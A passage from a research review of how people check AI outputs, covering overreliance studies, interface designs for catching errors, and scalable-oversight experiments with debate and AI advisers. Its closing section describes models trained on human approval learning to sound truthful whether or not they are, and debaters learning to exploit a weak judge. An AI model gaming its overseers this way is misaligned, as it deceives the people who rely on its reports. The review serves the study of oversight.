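| Dashboard | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 15% | 14% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 13% | 10% | 52 min |
| Scripted chat about the user's own reasons | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 15% | 15% | 45 min |
| Language-model agent | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 7% | 13% | 62 min |

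When the AI was wrong, people who had started with the right answer kept it 57% of the time if they saw only the prediction, and 11% of the time if they used the agent. This rate was significantly lower with every explanation tool than without one, and significantly lower with the agent than with the dashboard. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People with the tools accepted more wrong predictions but also more right ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

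The catch rates and false alarm rates in the table follow from how often people agreed with the AI and how often they were right. With the agent, for example, people disagreed with the AI in 11% of decisions and were right in 63% of all decisions, 7 points below the AI's own accuracy of 70%. To lose 7 points, they must have rejected right predictions in 9% of decisions and wrong predictions in only 2%. The AI was wrong in 30% of decisions, so the catch rate was 2 ÷ 30, or about 7%, and the false alarm rate was 9 ÷ 70, or about 13%. Rounding in the published averages could move each catch rate by up to 2 points.

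Every explanation tool made people more likely to accept the AI's predictions, both right and wrong. People could barely tell right predictions from wrong ones to begin with (d′ was about 0.2), and none of the tools clearly improved on that. With the agent, d′ was about −0.4, because people rejected right predictions more often than wrong ones. That figure is rough, since each person saw only three wrong predictions.

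He and colleagues suggest that the tools created an illusion of explanatory depth. Some of the evidence fits this explanation, since people who gave higher ratings for understanding, trust and the usefulness of the explanations also tended to overrely on the AI more. People with the agent, who received the most fluent explanations, were also significantly worse than the other groups with tools at naming the facts that had most influenced the AI's predictions.

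However, the experiment didn't test the illusion directly, because participants never had to write out how the AI worked and then rate their understanding again. Their ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the tools, and those with the agent tended to find the AI slightly less understandable and predictable than the others did. If an inflated sense of understanding caused the overreliance, we would expect the group that overrelied most to report the most understanding.

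The results could have other causes. The tools gave reasons for each prediction whether it was right or wrong, so they may simply have persuaded people. People with the agent also took nearly three times as long as people who saw only the prediction, and may have been tired by the last few applicants. He and colleagues added the agent after registering their plan for the rest of the experiment, so its result needs repeating. They asked people how confident they were in each decision, but their main results don't include the answers. The study is therefore strong evidence that exploring explanations can increase overreliance, but weaker evidence about confidence.

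### Correcting a model can make people trust it less

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that correcting an AI's mistakes made people think worse of it, so acting on an AI's output doesn't always improve people's opinion of it. They showed 153 people 90 images in which an AI had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces, with mistakes in 18 of them. Everyone judged whether the boxes in each image were right. Some people also fixed the mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and were told that the AI would learn from this between rounds.

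The researchers had actually prepared all the boxes in advance. The AI's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. In all three groups, people who made corrections thought the AI was less accurate and trusted it less. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that they remembered the mistakes better because fixing a box takes more time and effort than approving one.

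In the 2020 study, the people who made corrections also differed from the others in believing that the AI was learning. Honeycutt and colleagues separated these two factors in their 2026 paper. Their first experiment put 107 people in four groups, which varied in whether people corrected the boxes or only judged them, and in whether they believed that the AI was updating. The AI's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout. Believing in the updates made no significant difference. People who made corrections were more likely to think that the AI had got worse, but they did not differ significantly from the others in trust or in their estimates of its accuracy (p = 0.050). The paper's abstract says that corrections lowered both, which fits the 2020 results better than the new ones. The data for two of the four groups came from the earlier study, so this is only partly a new test.

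Two further experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, used text instead of faces. An AI classified passages as coming from a history or a computer science textbook and listed the five words that had influenced it most. One group gave no feedback that they thought the AI would use. A second group corrected its classifications and rated its words, and a third also chose better words. Feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy in either experiment. But people in every group, including those who gave no feedback, thought that the AI improved over the three rounds, although its accuracy stayed at about 80%. The second of these experiments varied the order of the passages, so a lucky sequence can't explain this impression.

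Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference comes from how subjective the feedback was. A box either contains a face or it doesn't, so correcting it feels like fixing a faulty machine's mistakes. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best reveal a passage's subject, so choosing them may feel more like teaching the AI to think as they do. This is plausible, and it would help reconcile these results with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants could modify forecasts but weren't required to correct errors. But no experiment varied subjectivity while keeping the task otherwise the same. The text tasks also came with explanations, and those may be why the AI seemed to improve.

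If using an AI for 20 minutes makes people think it has improved when it hasn't, a study that compares their opinions before and after they get a steering control will overstate the control's effect, because their opinions would have risen anyway.

### Does correcting errors make them easier to notice?

These experiments can't answer that question, because people had to notice a mistake before they could correct it. The mistakes were also easy to notice. In 2020, all but 4 of the original 157 participants recognised at least 75% of the right images and at least 75% of the wrong ones, and the researchers excluded those 4. People's opinion of the AI as a whole did change.

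Correcting obvious mistakes might still help people catch subtle ones later. Researchers could test this by having one group correct the obvious mistakes and another only mark them, then giving both groups the same harder cases. If making corrections only makes people more suspicious, they should reject more outputs, both right and wrong, and d′ should stay the same. If it teaches them what the AI's mistakes look like, d′ should rise.

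### Do more active users rely on AI less?

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in people's mouse and keyboard activity. They recorded 77 people working with a GPT-4 chatbot that gave planted misinformation. People ranked items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers measured overreliance in the summary and the trip plan by the share of planted errors left in the finished work, and in the ranking task by how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.

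A clustering program then grouped similar stretches of activity, each 10 to 60 seconds long, and the researchers looked for groups associated with high or low overreliance. People with low overreliance often began by reading the task carefully. In the trip task, they usually pasted text one to three times a minute and sometimes edited it afterwards, while people with high overreliance pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and didn't edit the text. In the ranking task, some people with high overreliance switched between the chatbot and their own list three or four times in ten seconds, checking the chatbot's answer before each choice.

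Being active therefore did not prevent overreliance. Some people who overrelied heavily even doubted and questioned the chatbot. In the ranking task, nine people would pause for a long time, then write and rewrite a follow-up such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant reported discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me." By contrast, a participant who overrelied less asked what conditions on the moon were like and how each item could be used, then used the replies to work out the ranking alone.

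The nine people's follow-ups were unlikely to succeed, because the researchers had instructed the chatbot to stick to its wrong ranking and invent convincing reasons for it. The same follow-ups might have worked with a model that corrects itself when challenged. Liu and colleagues also note that people may copy and paste because they are short of time, poorly motivated or unfamiliar with the subject. Participants had 15 minutes per task, and the researchers had chosen tasks that were hard to finish in that time without the chatbot.

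Catching errors may also lead people to edit, rather than the other way around. Someone who spots a false admission price in a pasted paragraph will probably edit it, so the edit isn't evidence that editing helped them find the error. Because the study measured overreliance in the finished work, removing an error also directly lowers a person's overreliance score. And the analysis assigned each stretch of activity the score for the whole task, so it can't show whether someone was reading, editing or asking a question when they noticed a particular mistake.

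Randomly assigning some people to edit a draft and others only to judge it would give a clearer answer. The loan study comes closer to this because it assigned tools at random. The group with the language-model agent could ask it anything and spent the longest on the task, but caught the fewest wrong predictions.

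## Which interface designs have improved detection?

Some interfaces have helped people catch more wrong outputs. Most of these either let people inspect an output more closely or make them stop and think before accepting it, and few let them steer the AI. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) lists several such proposals, including warnings and displays of the AI's reasoning, and notes that they often improved error detection, speed or people's opinion of the tool.

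### Stepping through a maths solution

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 students at two US universities check ten solutions to school maths problems. Nine solutions each contained a different kind of planted error, and one was correct. Students judged whether each solution was correct and, if they thought it was wrong, typed which step contained the error.

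One of the problems is to find the area in square feet of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The width is 60 inches, or 5 feet, and the length is 10 feet, so the answer is 50. A faulty solution might convert 60 inches to 6 feet and get 60.

Each student saw all ten solutions in one of four formats. The first was plain text with the problem, the reasoning and the answer. The second showed the reasoning one step at a time, with buttons to go forward and back. The third turned each step into a line of simple code that students could play through. The fourth was a diagram, in which a box reading "60 inches" might have an arrow to a box reading "6 feet".

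| | Plain text | Stepped text | Stepped code | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step found | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Average time per solution | 64.7 seconds | 59.5 seconds | 60.1 seconds | 57.9 seconds |

People were significantly better at judging solutions and finding the faulty step with each of the three new formats than with plain text. The new formats didn't differ significantly from one another in accuracy, and no two formats differed significantly in time. The paper prints the same overall test result for accuracy, faulty steps and time, almost certainly a copying error, but it reports the comparisons between pairs of formats separately.

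The new formats are inspection controls. Students could move through a solution, but they couldn't correct it or ask for another.

### A 90% score for rejecting everything

A student who called every solution wrong without reading any would have scored 90%, more than the average in any of the four groups. Higher accuracy in this study could therefore mean that students became better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, or only that they became more willing to reject solutions.

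Students must have caught more errors with the diagram, between 84% and 95% compared with between 71% and 82% with plain text, depending on how they judged the right solutions. The scores don't show how many more right solutions they rejected. In the hypothetical example below, d′ is the same for both formats, and students catch more errors with the diagram only because they are more suspicious.

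| Hypothetical example | Plain text | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 73% | 88% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 40% |
| d′ | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Correct verdicts if 9 solutions in 10 are wrong | 73.5% | 85.5% |
| Correct verdicts if 1 solution in 10 is wrong | 79% | 63% |

These rates reproduce the real accuracy scores almost exactly. But if the AI were usually right, people would make far more wrong judgments with the diagram than with plain text.

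Each student saw only one right solution, so each format had only about 31 chances for a false alarm. False alarm rates of 20% and 40% would mean that about 6 students in one group and 12 in the other rejected the right solution, and chance could well produce that gap. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance between right and wrong solutions. They wanted to include all nine kinds of error, and they thought that matching them with nine right solutions would make the task too tiring, at 18 problems per student.

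Finding the faulty step is stronger evidence, because a student can't do it just by rejecting more solutions. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a student who rejected everything and guessed the step would be right 14% to 25% of the time. In the hypothetical example, students with the diagram reject about 16 more of every 100 wrong solutions, so guessing would lead them to name at most four more faulty steps. In the real study, the share of faulty steps that students found was 19 percentage points higher with the diagram than with plain text.

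This doesn't entirely rule out greater suspicion as an explanation. A student with a vague doubt about step 3 might ignore it in one format but report it in another, and would get credit if the error was in step 3. But the doubt would still have to be about the step with the error, so students were responding to something in the solutions.

### Was it the interactivity?

Besides adding buttons, all three new formats put the problem beside the solution, summarised the key numbers and gave each variable its own colour. Any of these differences from plain text could have helped. To find out whether stepping through a solution matters, researchers would need to compare the new formats with a static page that has the same layout, summary and colours.

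Students who used the diagram did about as well as those who used the code format, although their opinions differed. Of the diagram group, 97% were neutral or positive about seeing one step at a time, compared with 57% of the code group, so students' opinions alone don't show which format works better.

Schröppel took problems from the same collection as Zhou and colleagues, but clickable steps didn't improve people's judgement in that study. Differences in the solutions and errors might explain the different results. Schröppel's clickable solutions were about three times as long as the plain ones, because each step repeated the information needed to check it, whereas Zhou and colleagues tried to keep the reasoning the same in every format. Zhou and colleagues also used planted errors, while Schröppel used real mistakes by a model that solved about 95% of the problems. The few mistakes such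 a model still makes may also be hard for people to spot.

When Schröppel's participants recognised a mistake and told the AI what was wrong, the AI reached the right answer 36% of the time with the clickable steps and 60% with plain text. Those averages come from only 13 and 24 people respectively, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions interrupt a quick decision and make the person reason about it. Doctors sometimes use them when diagnosing patients, for example by working through a checklist or pausing before they settle on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They analysed the choices of 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less.

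A simulated AI suggested what to replace in each meal and gave reasons. In a quarter of the meals, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to choose an answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

| When the AI was wrong | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
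|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

Cognitive forcing raised the catch rate from 36% to 52%, and its three versions didn't differ significantly. But when the AI was wrong, people who used cognitive forcing still found the right ingredient much less often than people who had no AI.

Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient about as often with cognitive forcing (57%) as when they saw the suggestion immediately (56%), so if they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply that they accepted about 67% of right suggestions with cognitive forcing and 72% without it. They also imply that d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so people may have become better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones as well as more suspicious. However, the d′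 estimate comes from rounded averages, and the increase could be due to chance.

People found the tool more complex with cognitive forcing. In general, the more they liked and trusted a version of the tool, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. The benefits depended on the person. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking got the whole decision right (what to remove and what to replace it with) 11% of the time with cognitive forcing and 2% without it. For everyone else, the increase from 3% to 6% wasn't significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at the simpler task of finding the main source of carbohydrates.

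### Questioning an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether cognitive forcing helps people judge longer pieces of work. They had 214 people review AI-generated plans for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, and the drafts based on them. Three of the plans had a planted error that carried over into the draft: one plan included a wrong step, one left out a necessary step and one added irrelevant steps.

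Before giving their final feedback, 45 people answered a question about the AI's assumptions. They picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, either by choosing from a list or in their own words. Another 50 answered a what-if question, which asked them to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. Another 59 answered both, and the remaining 60 only clicked "Proceed". The researchers then read the feedback to see who had noticed the errors.

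People who questioned assumptions overlooked the fewest errors, and those who answered the what-if question overlooked the most. The difference between these two groups was significant (p = 0.008) but small to moderate (Cramér's V = 0.19, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). No other difference in overreliance was significant, so these results don't show that questioning assumptions was better than no prompt, or that answering both questions was better or worse than answering one.

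A further analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict this result. It estimates accuracy at 33% for people who questioned assumptions, 42% for those who answered both questions, 52% for those with no prompt and 58% for those who answered the what-if question. This order is the exact reverse of the one in the main results. The analysis also shows higher accuracy on plans with errors than on plans without them, which is again the opposite of the main results.

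The most likely explanation is that the adjusted analysis counted incorrect judgements as correct and vice versa. If so, the adjusted accuracy would be 67% with the assumptions question and 48% with no prompt. But the paper gives two very different p-values for this comparison (0.002 and 0.33), so the question's advantage over no prompt remains uncertain.

People's opinions didn't reliably predict what worked. They rated answering both questions as significantly more helpful than answering either one alone, but answering both didn't significantly reduce overreliance. They also found it more mentally demanding than answering only the assumptions question. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried each question and no prompt, six preferred the assumptions question, four the what-if question and one no prompt. One person who disliked the what-if question said it "interrupted my thought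 process."

The interviews also suggest how questioning assumptions could help. One person skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. The question about assumptions led them back to a step in the plan, where they found something to check. They realised that the AI seemed to be assuming it had information that wasn't in the task materials.

The two questions also differed in how specific they were. GPT-4o had written a separate set of possible assumptions for each step, while the what-if question used the same template every time. This difference may have mattered more than the kind of thinking each question prompted. A fairer comparison would give people equally specific what-if questions, such as "what if half of these reviews are about an older version of the app?"

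### Checking a text line by line

*LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026), a project at the South Korean university KAIST, applies cognitive forcing to AI search answers. Its tool, Thinking-box, adds prompts that encourage users to check an answer line by line. The prompts are based on common patterns of AI error but don't tell users whether a sentence is true.

In a study with 16 people, Thinking-box significantly improved their ability to filter out distorted claims, but it took more time and mental effort than a tool that had another AI judge the claims for them. KAIST's description of the results doesn't include a catch rate or a false alarm rate, so it's hard to say how much people improved or whether they also discarded more true claims. They might have, because prompts throughout a text could make all of it look doubtful.

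A simpler approach is to point people towards the sentences that most need checking. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 26 professionals who used an AI to develop stories about climate change. The AI's replies quoted from a set of research documents. One version of the tool showed the quotes as plain text with numbered links to their sources. The other underlined each quote in a colour that showed how closely it matched its source (green for a strong match, yellow for partial and red for weak), and clicking on a quote opened the document at that passage.

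The researchers checked all 84 quotes that the tool had marked yellow or red and found that 79 were wrong, including 37 that the AI had made up. People also gave these quotes more attention, hovering over each low-confidence underline 3.2 times on average, compared with 0.9 times for each high-confidence one.

Average hovers per person rose from 3.5 in the plain version to 21.4 in the coloured version, but this overstates how much more people checked. The plain version only had numbered links to hover over, while the coloured version also had underlines, which accounted for 95% of its hovers. Hovers over the numbered links fell to about 1.2 per person. People opened sources 2.6 times on average with the colours and 1.8 times without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

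Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether people caught the wrong quotes, but people trusted the coloured version more (5.1 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale) and found it easier to steer (4.8 against 4.1), even though the colours gave them no new way to change what the AI wrote. The main drawback was a possible increase in information overload, from 2.2 to 2.9, which fell just short of significance. Each task lasted 20 minutes in both versions, so the study doesn't show whether the colours would save or add time.

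A green underline shows only that the words appear in the source, which could itself be wrong or out of date. One participant complained of outdated sources.

### What the better designs have in common

The designs with the best evidence gave people a specific claim to check, something to check it against, and a verdict to reach.

| Design | Claim to check | Evidence to check it against | Verdict | Effect on detection |
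|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-through solutions (Zhou and colleagues) | One step of a calculation | The numbers in the problem | Right or wrong, and which step | More errors found |
| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | One suggested ingredient | The photograph of the meal | A choice of ingredient | More errors caught, but worse than with no AI |
| Assumptions question (Ghosh and colleagues) | One assumption behind a step | The task and its documents | Feedback on the plan and draft | Better than the what-if question, but not clearly better than no prompt |
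| What-if question (Ghosh and colleagues) | An imagined change to the plan | Mostly the user's imagination | Feedback on the plan and draft | No improvement |
| Coloured underlines (Xu and colleagues) | One quote | The passage it came from | None | Not measured |

In tests, programmers were also much better at judging AI-written code when they could approve or reject one input-output pair at a time.

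The kind of evidence an interface shows also affects detection. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking AI-generated answers about a document: the full document alone, the full document plus passages picked out by a search tool, and an explanation written by a language model. The passages and the explanations both saved time, but people who saw explanations relied on the AI more and were worse at noticing wrong answers. An explanation can repeat the answer's mistake, while passages let readers check the answer against the document's own words. The passages were a good compromise for simple checks, though the full document may be better for complex ones.

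That difference may explain why the redesigned agent trace, whose checklist followed the agent's own account, didn't help people catch more errors. But Schröppel's participants had specific steps and the original problem, and had to give a verdict, yet they still did no better than people with plain text. The pattern is therefore a reasonable guide for designers, but following it doesn't guarantee better detection.

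The experiments provide the least evidence on whether requiring a verdict helps, because the comparison groups usually had to give one too. For example, students with plain text also had to name the faulty step, so this requirement can't explain why students using the other formats did better. It may still have made every group more careful than people who don't have to give a verdict. Researchers could test this by having some people mark each step of a solution as right or wrong while others only read it, then asking both groups whether the whole solution is correct. About half the solutions would need to be correct, so that nobody could score well by rejecting them all.

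## What does this imply for overseeing AI that people cannot check alone?

The students who checked the area of a bathroom floor could have calculated it themselves, but scalable oversight deals with work that the reviewer can't redo. Suppose the manager of a chemical plant, who isn't a chemist, has to approve or reject an AI's safety analysis of a new process. Her verdict may also affect the AI's later behavior, because developers often train models to produce more of what people rated highly.

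She can still ask, "What happens if the cooling fails?" Her question is a steering control because it determines what the AI writes next. Several proposed oversight methods let the human judge ask questions like this. The answer might expose a mistake, but it comes from the system she is checking, and she has to know enough to ask about the cooling.

Researchers face a similar difficulty because they cannot score an experiment without knowing the right answers. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used a method called sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021. The researchers choose a task on which the model does better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants do the task without expert help, and the researchers then use experts or an answer key to score the results.

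### Chatting with an unreliable model

Bowman and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to two groups of five people. One group answered exam questions from many subjects, and the other had five minutes to answer each question about a roughly 5,000-word story. They answered 100 questions with a chatbot and 100 without it. They could ask the chatbot anything and reset it to clear its earlier replies. The results exclude the best performer in each group, who had scored higher alone than the chatbot did.

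| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% right | 48.6% right |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% right | 59.2% right |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% right | 66.9% right |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% right | 76.8% right |
| Average confidence alone | 54% | 38% |
| Average confidence with the chatbot | 80% | 75% |

People using the chatbot did much better than people alone or the model alone. Their confidence also rose, and this was mostly justified, although it slightly exceeded their accuracy on the exam questions. But even when the participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was wrong on 19% of the exam questions and 12% of the story questions.

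The study doesn't report a catch rate, and people could have gained this much on the exam questions without exposing any of the model's mistakes by questioning it. Suppose a person knows the answers to 43% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. She will score about 57% alone. If she copies the model's answer wherever she would have guessed, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, she will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%, which is what people with the chatbot scored. The same calculation gives 72% for the story questions, about five points below the real result. On those questions, people could also check what the model told them by asking for a quote and looking it up in the story.

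Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and suggested the same explanation. People sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. They probably asked more about questions they found difficult, so the difference doesn't show that asking did harm, but it also gives no evidence that longer questioning helped them find the right answer.

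Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment on subjects that participants knew little about. They gave 192 people four questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants answered, questioned a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand.

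People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time. They ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, a catch rate of 37.5%. The overall score implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's right answers, so d′, a measure of how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones, was about 0.6.

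Questioning accounts for only some of those 72 catches. In 20 of them, the chatbot gave the right answer this time. In 40, people drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies. Questioning can therefore expose errors, but here it exposed roughly a fifth of them, and people lost more by rejecting right answers than they gained.

### Adding an opponent

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that it would be harder to lie than to refute a lie. An opponent can also raise questions that the judge wouldn't know to ask. For example, if the plant's safety analysis ignores the cooling system, a second AI can point this out to a manager who would not have thought of it.

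The first experiments, which used short, fixed debates, were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both did not help people who hadn't read the whole text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, by the same team later that year, added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

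In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let the judge take part in the debate. Most of their debaters were students on New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science fiction story, but the judge could see only the short passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge could ask questions, say how likely each answer was to be right, and either continue or end the debate. For comparison, judges in other sessions questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

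Judges were right 84% of the time with debates and 74% with an adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, there was no difference between the formats. Judges could ask questions in both formats, so the gain with human debaters shows the value of an opponent but can't be used to judge whether questions helped. Letting judges decide when to stop may even have hurt. In a third of the mistaken debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, before anyone could respond to the judge's final reasoning.

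Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether judges' questions help, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used stories from the same collection, with GPT-4 Turbo as debater and adviser, and collected 953 verdicts from 21 trained judges. In some sessions, judges read a finished debate, and in others they could comment or ask questions between rounds. Judges were right about 88% of the time in both cases. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because judges who ask questions can steer a debate towards whatever they are unsure about.

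Of these experiments, this one comes closest to isolating a steering control. If the verdicts were spread evenly over the study's four formats, the comparison could have missed a difference of up to about six percentage points. The debaters may also have left little for the judge to add, since each already had a reason to attack the other's weakest claim.

Questions might matter more with a single adviser, because nobody else will raise an objection. Judges were wrong in 22% of the sessions with an adviser, compared with 12% of the debates. In 74% of the mistaken verdicts with an adviser, the judge had failed to get the adviser to reveal key evidence, often despite trying. If an adviser offers no contrary evidence, a judge who can't see the story has trouble telling whether the adviser is hiding it or none exists. Every adviser session in the study included questions, asked by either the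 human judge or GPT-4 Turbo, and the results did not differ significantly between the two.

More recent studies use disputed facts instead of stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 correctly 70.1% of the time after a debate. AI judges with assigned human personas reached 78.5%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) recruited 507 people, about half of whom began with a false belief about the topic they were judging. Each person chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical topic, read one session with Claude Opus 4.5 as either debater or adviser, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with a debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with an adviser.

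The rise with a debate overstates the debate's effect, because that group began below the 50% expected from guessing, and its accuracy would probably have risen even if everyone had tossed a coin afterwards. Two other groups also read a debate before discussing it with others. The percentages for all three groups correspond to 157 right answers out of 324 (48%) before the debates and 190 (59%) after them. Guessing would rarely produce a result as high as 59%, so the debates probably helped. But only 80 people had an adviser, and the ten-point gap between 59% and 49% could still be due to chance.

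People's confidence after a debate also helped predict whether their verdicts were right. In a pooled sample, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Google DeepMind tested another way to help human reviewers. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked people to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant had already searched the web, picked out quotes, reasoned about them and reached a verdict on each sentence. The assistant was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone.

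The assistant ran 50 times on each sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that reached the most common verdict. This automates asking again, and it worked fairly well. On the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of runs agreed, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, which implies about 92% on the rest. Sending just those 280 to people and combining their votes raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. But the figures imply that more than half of the assistant's mistakes, about 125 of 236, were on sentences that no person reviewed because the assistant's runs mostly agreed.

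Jain and colleagues then varied what people saw when they judged the uncertain sentences. Of the nine kinds of help, only search results with quoted evidence significantly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. With only this evidence, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's hidden verdict was right, and from 61.5% to 64.0% when it was wrong. If we count disagreement with the verdict as rejecting it, d′ rose from about 0.9 to 1.2.

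Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing people two full analyses with opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate, neither helped nor hurt. The combined system reached 91.3% with the quoted evidence and a new set of votes.

The benefit disappeared when Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more practised pool of raters, whose unaided accuracy on all the sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. The quoted evidence no longer helped with the uncertain sentences, and the version with reasoning, verdict and confidence made people significantly less accurate than having no help. An interface that suits beginners may therefore need retesting once they become skilled.

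Evidence can also fail to help people who already know the AI's answer. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The freelancers' final answers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, so both groups again did about as well as if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

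After doing research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, even with a $15 bonus for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. A separate group of ten people did research without seeing an AI answer. Their average accuracy was 73%, but two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. The group is too small to show that hiding the answer helps.

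The results up to late 2026 therefore favour debate over a lone adviser, at least when the adviser is wrong half the time and the judge can't see the source. It is less clear whether debate beats an AI that picks its own answer and is usually right. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any oversight method had shown such an advantage. Carro and colleagues' adviser also argued for an assigned side rather than picking its own answer. Only Khan and colleagues compared debates in which judges could ask questions with debates in which they couldn't.

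### What ordinary user studies leave out

In most user studies, the AI stays the same while people learn to check it, but in training, the AI also adapts to the people checking it. Michael and colleagues argue that if people can't tell true answers from false ones, training on their approval will teach a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

A hypothetical example shows how this could weaken a good interface. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and reviewers catch 90% of the 50 obvious ones and 10% of the 50 subtle ones, for an overall catch rate of 50%. If training removes every kind of error they caught and leaves the rest, 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones will remain. The same reviewers with the same interface will catch 18% of those. The model has become more accurate, but a user study from before the training would greatly overstate how well people can check it. The catch rate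 may fall less than this if the model learns a skill that prevents both kinds of error, because training would then remove subtle errors too.

The direct evidence is limited. Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate when the researchers selected the most persuasive of several adviser arguments, but more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. The judges were AI models, and the researchers did not train the adviser. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

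Reviewers may also lack the knowledge to test an answer. The clinician who caught an invented fever had a temperature to compare it with and knew what counts as a fever. The plant manager might read the correct pressure in the analysis and not realise that it is dangerous. Many people who succeeded in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment did so by finding contradictions. That strategy will fail against a model that is consistently wrong or deliberately avoids contradicting itself.

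An AI critic can supply some of the knowledge a reviewer lacks. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), earlier studies found that AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the critics also invented problems. A reviewer who can't check the critiques may catch more errors but also reject more good work, so d′ might not rise.

### Five rules for designers

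These rules apply to tools that require a person to approve or reject an AI's work. They draw on ordinary user studies as well as the oversight experiments, and the evidence for them varies.

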